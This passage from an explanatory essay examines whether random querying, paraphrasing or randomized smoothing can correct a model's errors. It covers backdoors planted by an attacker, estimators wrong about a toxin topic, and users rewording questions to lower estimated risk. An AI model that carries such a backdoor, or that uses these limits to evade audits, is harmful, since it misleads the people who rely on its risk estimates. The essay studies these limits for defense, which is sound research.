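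Another method covers linear functions of real numbers within a bounded region. Here x + r could fall outside the region, so the defender picks two random points on a line through x, chosen so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The defender fits a straight line to the model's answers at those two points and extends it to estimate the answer at x, then repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates. The error grows with the number of inputs, although the number of queries doesn't. With 100 inputs, the model has to be within 0.00005 of the correct answer nearly everywhere to guarantee a corrected answer within 0.1.

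The loss of accuracy is worse for polynomials, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of it is unavoidable if the defender has only the model's answers. Suppose a function has 400 inputs whose squares sum to s, where s is at most 1, and compare the polynomial (1 − s)² with a function that is always zero. The two differ by less than 0.0025 on all but 0.004% of the region, but at the center the polynomial equals 1. A model that always returns zero would pass nearly any random audit against either function. Its answers can't show whether the correct value at the center is 0 or 1, whatever queries the defender chooses.

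If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the model is no better than collecting the same number of labeled examples, because neither helps with an input the defender hasn't seen. Even so, Kaneko calls this kind of defense the natural response when a defender can't collect enough examples of a backdoor's trigger.

### Why rephrasing a question doesn't randomize it

None of these results covers the probability of a claim in ordinary language. The problems they do cover have algebraic structure. Difficulty alone isn't the obstacle, since the permanent is also very hard to compute, and *Quantum learning algorithms imply circuit lower bounds* (2020) cites an even harder problem that is random self-reducible, one as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

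Other hard problems probably lack such a correction method. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and one of them is deciding whether an event in a Bayesian network has a probability above zero. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that if any NP-complete problem had a correction method that chose all its queries in advance, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

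For claims in ordinary language, the closest substitute is to ask the same question in different words. But the correction methods need each query to be random on its own, and the answers together to determine the answer to the original question. Paraphrases meet only the second condition. In the earlier example, the estimator is wrong on every question about one rare family of chemicals, so it would answer all 11 paraphrases of such a question wrongly, and the majority vote would be wrong too. Eleven queries drawn at random from all traffic would almost certainly avoid the error, but their answers, such as the probability of rain in Montreal, wouldn't help determine the answer about the chemical.

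A similar problem arises even in mathematics. The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the result. A user with scores of 3 and 1 could add a random number to both before each query. The gap would still be 2, so a program that is wrong whenever the gap is 2 would be wrong every time.

Goldwasser and colleagues make the same objection to randomized smoothing, a defense that queries a model at many points close to the input and combines the answers. Smoothing can protect a model without a backdoor against small input changes designed to cause errors. But an attacker who plants a backdoor can corrupt the model's answers at every point near the target, with no noticeable effect on its average accuracy.

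Adding a random second claim to a query doesn't help either. The chance that some steps yield a toxin equals the chance that they do and it rains in Montreal, plus the chance that they do and it doesn't rain. Any second claim could replace rain, but both queries would still include the toxin. An estimator might return 0.5% for the toxin when the posterior probability is 20%, and correctly give rain a 5% chance. It could then return 0.025% and 0.475% for the two combinations, which add up to the same wrong answer of 0.5%.

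Rephrasing still helps against errors that depend on exact wording. If a user rewrites a question until the estimated risk falls, a system could undo the effect by generating random paraphrases and taking the median of their estimates. This doesn't work if the estimator is wrong about the topic itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader patterns common in real data would allow this kind of correction, and whether access to a model's weights would help. Parts of a prediction already have the structure this correction needs. In the example of the missing theory, the final step is to compute 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, and random queries could secure a program that does this arithmetic. But the second theory's probability of 0.1 has to come from the network, and no known formula recovers it from the network's answers to random questions.
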